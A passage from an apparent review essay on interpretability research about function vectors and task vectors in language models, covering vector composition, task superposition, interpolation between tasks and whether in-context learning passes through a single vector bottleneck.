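| Present to past tense | 0.89 / 0.18 / 0.29 | 0.96 / 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.93 / 0.94 |
| English to French | 0.45 / 0.16 / 0.06 | 0.75 / 0.32 / 0.12 | 0.84 / 0.13 / 0.17 |
| Antonyms | 0.25 / 0.02 / 0.07 | 0.53 / 0.26 / 0.17 | 0.67 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| Singular to plural | 0.90 / 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.89 / 0.43 / 0.53 | 0.98 / 0.69 / 0.69 |
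| Capitalize | 0.91 / 0.64 / 0.76 | 0.94 / 0.63 / 0.70 | 0.99 / 0.93 / 0.95 |
| Capitalize first letter | 0.75 / 0.76 / 0.95 | 0.85 / 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.67 / 0.60 / 0.68 |
| Product to company | 0.35 / 0.30 / 0.41 | 0.47 / 0.44 / 0.60 | 0.49 / 0.34 / 0.34 |

On GPT-J, the composed vector beats the extracted one on seven of the eight tasks. For capitals it nearly doubles few-shot accuracy, a recovery ratio of 1.9, but mainly because few-shot accuracy is only 0.32. GPT-J named most capitals correctly in Hendel and colleagues' experiments, so here it is probably failing to infer the combined task from ten demonstrations. The composed vector avoids this problem because it comes from prompts for simpler tasks.

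Most of the low scores are not caused by adding vectors. For English to French on the 70-billion-parameter model, the composed vector scores only 0.17, but a vector extracted directly from the combined task scores just 0.13. Addition fails most clearly on the capitals task with Llama 2 13B, where the extracted vector scores 0.73 and the composed one 0.37. On the same task, the composed vector scores higher than the extracted one with GPT-J, and both score above 0.9 with the 70-billion-parameter model. Whether two tasks combine evidently depends on the model as much as on the tasks.

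### Which tasks should combine?

Todd and colleagues suggest that selecting a word and transforming it may rely on complementary mechanisms. In the list example, one part of the vector could direct attention heads to "France" and another could make later layers turn a country into its capital, without either interfering with the other.

Order doesn't matter for such pairs either, which helps because a sum of vectors has no order. Taking the last of five countries and then finding its capital gives "Paris", and so does converting all five to capitals and then taking the last. But doubling 5 and then adding one gives 11, while adding one first and then doubling gives 12, even though the two vectors have the same sum in both cases.

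But all eight tasks in the table pair a selection with a transformation, so we can't tell from these results whether such pairs combine better than others. We need a test that combines two transformations to find out.

In *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested adding learned vectors. They trained a vector for each of four tasks on Llama 3 8B, using ten word pairs per task, and added it to the last token's activations at layer 4. Fitting 4,096 numbers to so few pairs can easily lead to overfitting, so they penalized large entries and encouraged the vector to use few attention heads. They then added two trained vectors, for example the antonym vector and the English-to-French vector, and tested whether the sum turned an English word into the French word for its opposite. For comparison, they trained a new vector on ten examples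 of the combined task.

| Combined task | Sum, exact match | Retrained, exact match | Sum, accepted by GPT-4 | Retrained, accepted by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French antonym | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| German antonym | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| French synonym | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| German synonym | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The antonym results are better evidence than the synonym results because translating a word into French without finding its antonym gives the wrong answer. In the synonym task, translation alone would often give an acceptable French synonym. That may be why the sum scores 0.64 on French synonyms when the synonym vector alone scores only 0.35 on English ones.

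On French antonyms, the sum scored 0.32, with a standard deviation of 0.14 over repeated runs. This is roughly what one could hope for, given that the translation vector alone scored 0.80 and the antonym vector 0.51. If errors on the two steps were independent, the model would get both right about 41% of the time. So two transformations can combine, at least when the vectors come from training. The retrained vectors score higher, so the sum is not the best single vector for the task.

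These combined tasks have no usable few-shot score. Even on three of the four single tasks, Nguyen and colleagues report an exact-match score of 0.000 for ten-shot prompting, lower than zero-shot. The cause is probably a problem with output format, since in other papers models of similar size do well on antonyms and French with ten demonstrations.

### How demonstrations add up within one prompt

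The claim about individual demonstrations has stronger support. Wang and colleagues measured what each one contributes to a function vector by restricting what the last token could attend to. If a prompt has five demonstrations, they ran it five times, each time letting the last token read from only one demonstration and the query. This gave five vectors v₁ to v₅. They then fitted weights w so that

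v_full ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₅v₅

where v_full is the function vector from the unrestricted prompt. They fitted one set of weights to a whole batch of prompts, so each weight belongs to a position in the prompt and not to a particular word pair.

The fit was close. For Gemma 2 2B, the mean cosine similarity between the fitted and actual vectors was at least 0.925, and the mean R² (the share of variation the fit explains) was at least 0.875. When Wang and colleagues injected the fitted vector into a bare prompt, it kept most of the actual vector's accuracy. A preliminary check with 20 demonstrations on two tasks gave similar results.

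Some of this additivity is built into attention, because a head's output is always a weighted sum of the vectors it reads, and a function vector is a sum of head outputs. Demonstrations of the same task also presumably contribute similar vectors, which would raise the cosine. Wang and colleagues ran a null test and concluded that the fit isn't trivial. The more informative result is that the same weights work for many different prompts.

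The weights depend on the kind of demonstrations in the prompt. In ordinary prompts, the heads mainly favor recent demonstrations. In prompts where two thirds of the demonstrations fit more than one task, they favor the unambiguous ones. To find out how the model identifies these, Wang and colleagues blocked attention between demonstrations, so that each one's hidden states contained nothing about the others. In ten-shot prompts for an ambiguous past-tense task, the three unambiguous demonstrations received 61% of the heads' attention to demonstrations normally, but only 32% with the block, close to the 30% an even split would give. So at least on this task, the model has to compare demonstrations with one another to find the useful ones.

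Comparing them could improve the function vector in two ways, by changing which demonstrations the heads attend to or by changing the information they read there. Wang and colleagues switched each effect on separately. Let F(a, b) be the vector's accuracy, where a is 1 if the attention pattern comes from the normal run and 0 if it comes from the blocked one, and b is the same for the information. Their estimate of the benefit from attention is the average of what it adds in the two cases:

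benefit from attention = ½[F(1, 0) − F(0, 0)] + ½[F(1, 1) − F(0, 1)]

This was usually larger than the corresponding benefit from the information, and more consistently positive. The contributions therefore add up only once the weights are fixed. A new demonstration contributes its own vector and can also change the weights of the others.

The same additivity suggests what should happen when a prompt mixes two tasks. Let V₁ and V₂ be the vectors from prompts that show only one task each. If a share λ of the demonstrations comes from the first task and all of them have equal weight, the mixed prompt should produce roughly

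λV₁ + (1 − λ)V₂

which is a point on the line between V₁ and V₂. Wang and colleagues mention mixed-task prompts as a phenomenon their account could help explain, but their own prompts always had one intended task.

### Prompts that mix tasks

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) had already observed something very similar to this in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. They gave GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B prompts with 20 demonstrations of each of three or four tasks, in random order. In one set, every demonstration added two numbers, but the answers were in digits, English, French or Spanish. In one example, with the query "91 + 83", Llama 3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 0.52, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22. Xiong, Cai and colleagues call this ability to perform several tasks at once task superposition.

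All three models gave substantial probability to at least two tasks in each of the four sets, though rarely in equal shares. Llama preferred digits, Qwen preferred English, and GPT-3.5 strongly preferred naming a country's capital to naming its continent or writing the country's name in uppercase. When the choices were a word's first or last letter, in upper or lower case, none of the models gave the last letter more than a tiny probability. In a separate test with six arithmetic tasks on Qwen1.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters, larger models generally had more of the right answers among their top six and matched the mix of demonstrations more closely.

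A model can split its probability between two tasks even if it never saw a mixed prompt in training. Xiong, Cai and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model to copy one character from a string of eight, and within each training prompt the position to copy stayed the same. When half the demonstrations in a prompt copied the second character and half copied the sixth, the model gave each answer a probability of about 0.5. When they changed the mix, the probabilities shifted with it.

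They describe the model's output as a weighted sum over tasks:

P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ P(output | task, prompt) · P(task | prompt)

The weights don't behave as the Bayesian account behind the work of Kwon and colleagues would suggest, despite the resemblance. Suppose a prompt has six demonstrations of one task and four of another, and a model assumes that they all come from a single task, with a 1% chance that any one of them is an error matching the other task. The odds in favor of the majority task are then 99⁶ to 99⁴, or about 9,800 to 1, so the model should give the minority task almost no weight. Probabilities that follow the mix fit better with a model that treats each demonstration as a separate draw from several tasks, or one that averages the demonstrations. The same paper constructs a seven-layer transformer that checks which task each demonstration fits, averages the results at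 the final token, and weights the answers accordingly. This proves that the architecture can mix tasks, but not that trained models do it this way.

### Moving between two task vectors

Xiong, Cai and colleagues looked for the mixture inside Llama 3 8B by extracting task vectors with Hendel and colleagues' method, averaged over 100 prompts. Vectors from prompts that mixed two tasks fell roughly on the line between the two single-task vectors, and those from prompts with equal shares of three tasks fell near the middle of the triangle formed by the single-task vectors. This is what we would expect if the effects of demonstrations add. However, the plots show only two directions out of 4,096, chosen because they separate the tasks best, so the mixed vectors could differ from a simple average in the other directions.

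They then skipped the mixed prompt and injected λV₁ + (1 − λ)V₂ directly, overwriting the last token's state for 100 queries at each value of λ. This also produced task superposition, but the model gave more probability to irrelevant outputs than it did with mixed prompts, especially when V₁ and V₂ were for translating numbers into German and Italian. The two correct answers usually remained the most probable, but their probabilities followed λ less closely than with mixed prompts.

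Both defects could come from the softmax function. Suppose, as a simplification, that each word's score depends linearly on the injected vector. Halfway between V₁ and V₂, each score is then the average of its two values. Averaging scores is not the same as averaging probabilities, because the softmax function turns the average into

P(word) ∝ √(P₁(word) · P₂(word))

where P₁ and P₂ are the word's probabilities with V₁ and V₂. A word now needs some support from both tasks. Consider a model with only three possible outputs:

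| Output | With V₁ | With V₂ | Average of the probabilities | Average of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German answer | 0.980 | 0.001 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Italian answer | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Irrelevant word | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The irrelevant word rises from 2% to 23% because neither task rules it out. The response to λ also becomes S-shaped, with most of the change near the middle, because in this example the odds between the two answers change by a factor of 980 × 980 as λ goes from 0 to 1. Real models are not linear, and Xiong, Cai and colleagues leave the explanation open. It would also help to know how much irrelevant output V₁ and V₂ produce on their own, since a single task vector rarely recovers the full few-shot accuracy.

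A mixed prompt avoids some of these problems, presumably because the later layers can still read the demonstrations.

### Why the answer settles on one task

Task superposition exists only until the model begins to answer. Xiong, Cai and colleagues report that after the first token, the model tends to continue with a single task. They call this generation collapse.

This follows from their weighted-sum formula. By Bayes' rule, the weight of each task after the first token is

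P(task | prompt, first token) ∝ P(task | prompt) · P(first token | task, prompt)

All four answers to "91 + 83" mean 174, but only the French one begins with "cent". Once the model has written "cent", only the French task fits the text so far, so the other tasks' weights drop to nearly zero. If two answers begin with the same token, both tasks can keep significant weight until the answers diverge. The same process helps a single injected vector produce a whole French sentence.

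The model therefore doesn't perform several tasks in a single answer. Xiong, Cai and colleagues calculate the probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A probability of 0.11 means that if we sampled many answers, about one in nine would be exactly that answer.

### Interpolation or selection?

Probabilities spread over several tasks could mean that the model blends tasks internally or that it picks one task for each prompt. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, tested these explanations on small transformers whose exact training tasks they knew.

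In one experiment, each sequence consists of rolls of one of three biased dice, and the model has to predict the next roll without knowing which die it is. The best strategy is to update the probability of each die after every roll. Suppose there are only two dice, a fair one and one that lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time. Every six triples the odds in favor of the biased die, and every other roll multiplies them by 0.6. After two sixes and a one, the odds are 3 × 3 × 0.6 = 5.4 to 1, so the probability that the die is biased is 0.84. The other experiments used Markov chains, in which each symbol's probability depends on the previous symbol, and linear regression.

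Yan and colleagues define a task's vector as its average hidden state after a long sequence, minus the average over all tasks. They found that the hidden state h at a given point was usually close to

h ≈ μ + Σ β_k θ_k + ν

where μ is the overall average, θ_k is the vector for task k, and ν depends on the current token. The weights β_k were never negative and always added up to 1, because the fitting procedure required it. But nothing in the procedure forced them to match the correct probabilities of the tasks, and they did so closely. In the two-dice example, a model like this would place its hidden state about 84% of the way from the fair die's vector to the biased die's.

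Next they moved the hidden state to random weighted averages of the task vectors and compared the output with the prediction those weights should produce. The intervention reduced the divergence between the two from 0.11 to 0.03 on dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 on Markov chains. Assigning the vectors to the wrong tasks removed most of the benefit, and divergence on Markov chains was then 0.14 to 0.20.

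If the model instead selected one task, its output should match the prediction for whichever task had the largest weight. Yan and colleagues calculated that prediction directly from the true tasks, which is the most favorable test of the selection hypothesis. This prediction matched the target only when one task had nearly all the weight. The steered model stayed close to the target at all weights, even when the tasks had similar weights, so these transformers interpolate between tasks.

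*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) supports a similar interpretation. When a patched task vector conflicted with other information about the task, the paper's small transformers made predictions that followed the vector, as if the later layers got the task probabilities from it.

These models average probabilities properly, whereas Llama 3 8B does not when given interpolated vectors. Yan and colleagues prove that two more transformer blocks can turn such weights into the correct prediction, and training on uncertain sequences rewards a model for learning to do this. Llama's training may have done less to reward correct handling of a half-German, half-Italian state. Yan and colleagues did not test sequences that mix two tasks, so their results don't settle why the small GPT-2 model follows the mix of demonstrations so closely.

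### Learning a task outside the mixture

If none of the dice in training lands on six more than a third of the time, no mixture of them will predict a six with probability one half. A model that only interpolates between them would therefore keep mispredicting a die that lands on six half the time, however many rolls it saw.

The second mode in the paper's title deals with this case. Yan and colleagues call it extrapolative task learning. The model stops relying on the dice it knows and uses statistics of the sequence itself. For a die, the ideal prediction under the distribution they drew their dice from is

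P(next roll is six) = (number of sixes so far + 1) / (number of rolls so far + 6)

With 10 sixes in 20 rolls, this gives 11/26, or 0.42, and it approaches one half as the rolls continue.

Three main tasks made up 90% of the training sequences, and Yan and colleagues varied the number of minor tasks that shared the rest. The model only interpolated when there were few minor tasks, but also learned to extrapolate when there were many. The two modes used nearly perpendicular directions in the hidden state. Removing the directions of the task vectors eliminated at least 84% of the model's gain from context on the main tasks and at most 13% on unfamiliar ones. Removing a separate set of directions eliminated 85% to nearly 100% of the gain on unfamiliar tasks and at most 4% on the main ones.

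The evidence from pretrained models is weaker. Yan and colleagues tested 12 models with up to 8 billion parameters on word tasks, such as antonyms and English to French, and on variants that also altered the input or the answer in an unnatural way. As demonstrations accumulated, hidden states for the ordinary tasks moved toward the right task vector, while those for the variants stayed nearly perpendicular to all of the task vectors. Gemma 3 4B was the only exception. These results are consistent with a second mode but don't establish one, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and Yan and colleagues did not intervene on these models.

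### Why mixing demonstrations doesn't compose tasks

The composed vector of Todd and colleagues is not an interpolation either. It starts at First-Copy and makes two changes, from copying to capitals and from first to last:

Last-Capital = First-Copy + (First-Capital − First-Copy) + (Last-Copy − First-Copy)

Mixed demonstrations should produce a vector close to the midpoint between First-Capital and Last-Copy, since averaging uses positive weights that add up to 1. That midpoint makes only half of each change from First-Copy. The composed vector lies in the same direction from First-Copy but twice as far away. An experimenter could inject vectors at several distances along this line and count how often the model answers "Rome", "France" and "Paris". If "Paris" became common only beyond the midpoint, that would explain why adding vectors can compose two tasks when mixing their demonstrations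 doesn't.

Behavior with mixed prompts already fits this picture. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on nine combined tasks. In one task, a star before two words means "replace each word with its opposite", and a hash sign after them means "swap the words". The demonstrations include "* Dry Lie → Wet Stand" and "Sad Less # → Less Sad", and usually some that use both symbols. The query "* Rich Humble #" requires both operations, so the answer is "Proud Poor".

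Demonstrations of the combined task helped, but adding more demonstrations of the two simple tasks usually made the models worse. For Llama 13B, average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of demonstrations of each simple task rose from 2 to 30. Accuracy fell because the models more often did only one of the tasks. When Liu, Xu and colleagues added demonstrations of opposites, for example, the models more often gave the opposites without swapping them. The chance of performing a task seemed to rise in proportion to its share of the demonstrations, much as in task superposition.

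The models seemed to match the query to demonstrations mainly by their symbols. When the combined demonstrations and the query used a different symbol from the simple demonstrations, the number of simple demonstrations hardly mattered. In Mistral 7B, attention outputs were about as similar between simple and combined queries as within each group, which suggests that the model didn't distinguish the combined query as a different kind of task.

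Spelling out the steps can help, but only if the model can tell which demonstration belongs to which step. Adding intermediate results to the combined demonstrations did not reliably improve accuracy, but Liu, Xu and colleagues got better results when they also rewrote each simple demonstration as a combined one, with a special symbol marking the missing step.

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. In its Bayesian model, a learner chooses among a fixed set of tasks, and a combined task outside that set has a prior probability of zero. More demonstrations can't raise it, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it. The learner can still solve the combined task if a plan divides it into steps that belong to the set and the prompt makes each step identifiable, though the errors from the steps accumulate.

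## Does in-context learning pass through a single vector?

On simple tasks, in-context learning mostly seems to pass through a single vector, at least from the middle layers up, but the demonstrations probably have some separate influence. High recovery can't settle whether there is a one-vector bottleneck, meaning that the model relies on such a vector when it has demonstrations, because recovery shows only that one vector is enough without them.

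To make the difference precise, write the model's answer as g(h, D, x). Here h is the last token's hidden state at layer L, D stands for the hidden states of the demonstrations, and x for those of the query. Attention heads above layer L can read both D and x. The basic experiment shows that g(θ, nothing, x) is often right. The bottleneck requires that, in an ordinary few-shot run,

g(h, D, x) ≈ g(h, D′, x)

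whatever other demonstrations D′ the experimenter substitutes above layer L. There are several ways to test this. An experimenter can make h and D disagree, remove the task information from h, or hide D from the upper layers.

### When the vector and the demonstrations disagree

Hendel and colleagues left demonstrations of one task in the prompt and overwrote the final arrow's state with a vector from another task that takes the same inputs but requires different outputs. Suppose the demonstrations map each letter to the next ("a → b") and the vector comes from capitalization ("a → A"). For the query "f", the model should answer "g" if its upper layers use the demonstrations and "F" if they use the vector.

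| Demonstrations in the prompt (A) | Injected vector (B) | Accuracy on A, no injection | Accuracy on B, with injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Uppercase | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past tense | Present to gerund | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The vector usually won, even though the upper layers could still read the demonstrations. This is the most direct evidence for the bottleneck.

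The demonstrations may still have had some effect. On a bare query, the first-item vector scored at least 0.96 in six of the seven models that Hendel and colleagues tested, and 0.74 in GPT-J. With conflicting demonstrations it scored 0.78. This comparison is rough because they don't name the model used for the conflict test, but they also suggest that the demonstrations may have lowered the score. Counting how many of the wrong answers were right for task A would help, since a high share would mean that the demonstrations were competing with the vector rather than that the vector was just imperfect.

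The vector could also win a conflict with the demonstrations without being the only influence on the answer. Suppose the vector adds 3 to the score of "F", while the upper heads attend to the demonstrations and add 2 to the score of "g". The model would answer "F", although the demonstrations contributed two of the five points added. In an ordinary run both contributions would favor the same answer, and the demonstrations might matter on hard queries. An attention head also uses the arrow's state to determine which tokens to attend to, so injecting a vector for capitalization could keep the heads from attending to next-letter demonstrations that they would otherwise have used.

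### Disabling the heads that write the vector

If the model could easily use the demonstrations instead of the function vector, it should still perform well without the heads that produce that vector. Yin and Steinhardt tested this in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), using 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked attention heads using Todd and colleagues' method, treated the top 2% as function-vector heads, and compared them with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Earlier research had credited induction heads with most of in-context learning.

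To disable a head, Yin and Steinhardt replaced its output with its average output over many tasks, which doesn't indicate any particular task. They measured ten-shot accuracy on 19 tasks that they hadn't used to choose the heads. Disabling function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than disabling induction heads, especially in the larger models.

But the two kinds of head are related. Few heads are in the top 2% for both, but a typical function-vector head still ranks around the top 5–10% for induction. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test, leaving the top function-vector heads intact when they disabled induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling the remaining function-vector heads still reduced it a great deal. In the smallest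 model, both kinds mattered about equally.

So normal few-shot runs depend on function-vector heads, which are not just useful for injection. This does not show that the heads pass on a single vector, because each head writes its own output at its own layer, and the output of later heads can depend on what earlier ones wrote.

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that some function-vector heads raise the right answer's score while others lower it. One head in layer 11 counted against the right answer on two rule-following tasks, but disabling it on antonyms lowered the right answer's score. Disabling a whole group of heads therefore measures their net effect, which could hide large contributions that cancel out.

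Some in-context learning seems to develop before function vectors do. Yin and Steinhardt examined saved copies of seven Pythia models from different stages of training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared only at around step 16,000, and many of them had earlier been induction heads. Accuracy continued to rise as they developed. The most likely explanation is that function vectors gradually replace a simpler mechanism that the model uses first.

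The vector also needs other heads to take effect. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* reports that injecting the vector for the pattern ABA raised accuracy to 86%, but that accuracy fell to 13% when nine retrieval heads at the last token were disabled. The vector supplies the rule, and these heads presumably fetch the item to repeat. This is consistent with the bottleneck, which allows the upper layers to read the query. However, when disabling heads lowers accuracy, the model may have lost the rule or just the ability to apply it.

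### Do the demonstrations matter once the vector is in place?

If the bottleneck were strict, overwriting the last arrow at layer L would stop the demonstrations from having any further effect through the upper layers. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* reports relevant results from injecting task vectors into Llama-13B with up to four demonstrations left in the prompt. One version of the experiment overwrote only the last arrow. Another overwrote every arrow, including those inside the demonstrations, each with a vector from a different ten-shot prompt. The table gives average accuracy over all tasks.

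| Demonstrations in the prompt | No injection (%) | Vector at the last arrow (%) | Vectors at every arrow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.28 | 72.26 | – |
| Two | 72.92 | 80.82 | 81.48 |
| Four | 81.52 | 84.66 | 85.64 |

With a vector injected at the last arrow, adding four demonstrations raised accuracy by 12.4 points. Although the last arrow's state at layer L came from a different prompt in both cases, this gain does not clearly refute the strict bottleneck, because the paper reports the best layer for each method. An injection at a very low layer hardly changes a few-shot run, since the layers above it can still extract the task from the demonstrations. With four demonstrations, the best score was therefore unlikely to fall much below the 81.52% the model reaches without injection. Only a comparison at one fixed middle layer would show how much the demonstrations add.

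As with counting, the demonstrations may also have helped before the injection, by changing how the model processed the query's own tokens.

Overwriting every arrow, rather than only the last, gained another 0.98 points with four demonstrations, and 2.1 points on two-way mappings such as case-swapping. If both versions overwrite the last arrow at the same layer, the extra gain must reach the answer from the other arrows, through the layers above. That would mean the upper layers can use task information from more than one position, though on average it helps only a little. It didn't help on linguistic tasks (92.36%, against 92.76% with one vector).

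The extra point could come from using more examples, so it doesn't show that the other arrows normally hold anything useful that the last one lacks. With four demonstrations, the five vectors come from prompts containing 50 demonstrations in total, while the single vector comes from ten. A fairer control would put five copies of one vector at the five arrows.

A cleaner test of the bottleneck hides the demonstrations from the upper layers without editing any hidden state. *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) introduces a method for this called layer-from context masking, which blocks all attention to the demonstrations or instructions from a chosen layer upward. If the model still translates correctly, the later tokens must already contain the information they need. According to Yang and colleagues, the paper found that models recognize the task in the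 middle layers, which agrees well with where task vectors work best.

This result suggests that the model can translate without access to the demonstrations after some layer, but it isn't evidence that the task information passes through a single vector. The sentence to be translated has many tokens, and each can carry task information through the masked layers. To test for a single vector, an experimenter would also have to remove that information from every token except the last.

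### Small transformers can learn with or without a vector

The transformer architecture doesn't force the model to use one vector, and experiments on small models show that ordinary training doesn't always produce one. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on synthetic tasks. In the main task, each prompt has its own list of six numbers, w, and the answer to an input x is w · x. The model has to infer w from the demonstrations. The ideal summary of the demonstrations is w itself, and its six numbers should fit easily into a 64-dimensional hidden state.

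A three-layer model formed a usable task vector. When Yang and colleagues injected it, the mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random guessing, although the few-shot prompt did better still. But the vector appeared only when nothing in the prompt separated each input from its output. When Yang and colleagues used a separator like the arrow in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, they found no sign of a task vector. They suspect that a pretrained model summarizes the task at the arrow because it has already learned what an arrow means, whereas the arrow has no prior meaning for a new model.

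Deeper models generally had weaker vectors. In an eight-layer model, performance with the vector was close to random, although the model could still learn the task from demonstrations. This is a fairly direct counterexample to the idea that transformers must learn in context through one transferable vector. Yang and colleagues suggest that a deeper model can work out the answer from the demonstrations in a single pass, with less need to store the task. However, they only extracted vectors from the activations, so a vector found by optimization might still have worked.

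They then changed the training so that the model had to form a vector. Alongside the usual error on few-shot prompts, they penalized the error on a bare query after injecting the few-shot hidden state from a chosen layer:

loss = error with demonstrations + error on a bare query with the injected state

When the chosen layer was not among the lowest, the vector now performed almost as well as the demonstrations, and few-shot performance hardly changed. The models also handled some unfamiliar prompts better. In one test the rule changed at the sixth position, and the models with a forced vector adapted much better than those without one. So a one-vector bottleneck hardly reduces these models' performance and can improve it, but they don't reliably develop one on their own.

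The variety of the training data can also determine which mechanism a model learns. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of K Markov chains. When K was small, the model memorized the chains. It pooled evidence from the whole sequence into a vector that identified the chain, and its later layers used that vector to retrieve the right probabilities. This closely resembles the two-stage process that Hendel and colleagues propose.

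When K was large, the model used an induction circuit instead. It looked back for earlier occurrences of the current symbol and averaged what came next. In the sequence "A B A C A B A", for example, B has followed A twice and C once, so the model should now give B a probability of about 2/3. With a different current symbol, the model would attend to different positions. It reads what it needs from the sequence each time rather than using a fixed summary of the task.

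A full summary would also be much larger here. Each of the ten symbols has its own set of next-symbol probabilities with nine free numbers, so the complete table has 90 numbers, while the model's hidden state has 64. Identifying one of a few memorized chains takes far less information. However, Gibson, Cui and Reddy show that the vector-based circuit can also handle new chains if its architecture is suitable. For intermediate values of K, the model learned the induction circuit first and later switched to the memorized chains.

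Large language models may likewise use a vector for familiar tasks and use the demonstrations directly for unusual ones like case-swapping, but the evidence for this comes from two-layer models and may not apply to models as large as Llama.

### Where the task information sits in the prompt

Li, Campbell and colleagues looked for task information throughout the prompt in Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Their prompts put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each answer. They trained linear classifiers to identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained from one token's hidden state. Once the model had read at least one complete demonstration, the classifiers were almost perfect, even on tokens such as "Q" and the line break that are the same in every task. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers compared only tasks that share a vocabulary.

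They then tested each of these states as a task vector by copying it to the same token in a bare prompt. On most tasks, accuracy was close to zero. Only the state from the colon just before the answer worked reliably.

A classifier can pick up any consistent trace of the task, including traces that the rest of the model ignores, so the readable information elsewhere isn't necessarily a second channel. The failure to transfer doesn't prove that those states are useless either. They might affect the answer only in combination, or only when the last token attends to them. Li, Campbell and colleagues found some signs of this. Copying the state at the colon after "Q" to the colon after "A" partly restored the task. Injecting a working task vector at certain other tokens in Qwen3 also had some effect.

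The usable state forms just before an answer, fades, and forms again before the next one. This counts against the idea that the bottleneck is a running summary that the model carries from token to token and keeps improving. Experiments with sub-task vectors found a similar pattern within a single answer, and on categorization the useful states were at the demonstrations' labels.

### Does the vector represent the task itself?

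If each task had a single internal representation, any prompt that conveys the task should produce it. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* compares function vectors from demonstrations with vectors from written instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". The usual method finds attention heads by shuffling the demonstrations' labels. An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so the experimenters replaced it with text that doesn't describe the task, such as a Wikipedia passage or an instruction for another task, and looked for heads that restored the right answer.

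They selected 20 heads for each kind of prompt. The two lists shared only four heads in the two Llama 3.1 8B models they tested and seven in the two Llama 3.2 3B models. The two routes are mostly separate, but they overlap far more than chance would predict. Two random lists of 20 from the 1,024 heads in an 8B model would share 0.4 heads on average.

Adding both vectors at once usually worked better than adding either alone, which could mean that they contain different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from adding a larger vector.

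The experimenters also recorded the outputs of the heads found with instructions while the model read demonstrations, and the outputs of the heads found with demonstrations while it read instructions. Accuracy usually fell less with the first combination. Heads that matter for instructions therefore seem to carry some information from demonstrations too, even though most of them are not on the demonstration list. The few heads on both lists could account for part of this. If they don't account for all of it, information from the demonstrations reaches the last token through more heads than a function vector includes.

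None of this refutes the bottleneck for demonstrations. Instructions and demonstrations could enter through different heads and still produce the same state in a later layer. In the shared heads, the outputs for the two kinds of prompt were more alike in later layers.

The function vector also depends on the format of the demonstrations. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, presented seven relations, such as antonyms and plurals, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions involving another language, and multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models, the function vector for a relation taken from open questions was nearly perpendicular to the one taken from multiple-choice questions.

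They also looked for heads whose outputs depend on the relation and not the format. They compared each head's outputs across 1,050 prompts to see whether prompts with the same relation gave similar outputs. Summing the outputs of the best heads produced what they call a concept vector. These heads are in similar layers to the function-vector heads, but the two groups hardly overlap.

One example shows the difference. Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt with three antonym pairs, then two translations into French, and the query "salty". Without an injection, the model assigned a probability of 49% to the start of the French word "salé" and only 2% to "sweet". They then added antonym vectors from each format. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

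| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions, French | "su", +31; "dou", +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from French prompts favored the beginnings of French words for "sweet", such as "sucré" and "doux". The function vector from multiple-choice prompts made the model start its answer with a bracket. So a function vector contains something like "give the antonym in this format", while the concept vector contains "antonym" with less information about the format.

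The bottleneck hypothesis can accommodate this. Demonstrations show a format as well as a rule, and a good summary of them should include both. The concept vectors are harder for the hypothesis to explain, since they seem to be a second representation of the same task. But they had little effect on bare prompts, and when Opiełka and colleagues searched for heads that affect the answer, they didn't find the concept heads, even when they moved activations between formats. The concept vector seems able to strengthen a task that the prompt already suggests, but not to start one. Opiełka and colleagues consider two explanations. The concept heads might detect the task and pass it to the function-vector heads, or they might be a backup that matters only when the main route fails. Disabling the two groups of heads separately and together would help distinguish these explanations.

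### The bottleneck hypothesis that survives

In-context learning does not always pass through a single vector. Small transformers can learn in context without a transferable vector, and large models given a single extracted vector often fail on tasks they can do from demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues limit their claim to cases where one vector is enough, and allow that complex tasks may need more.

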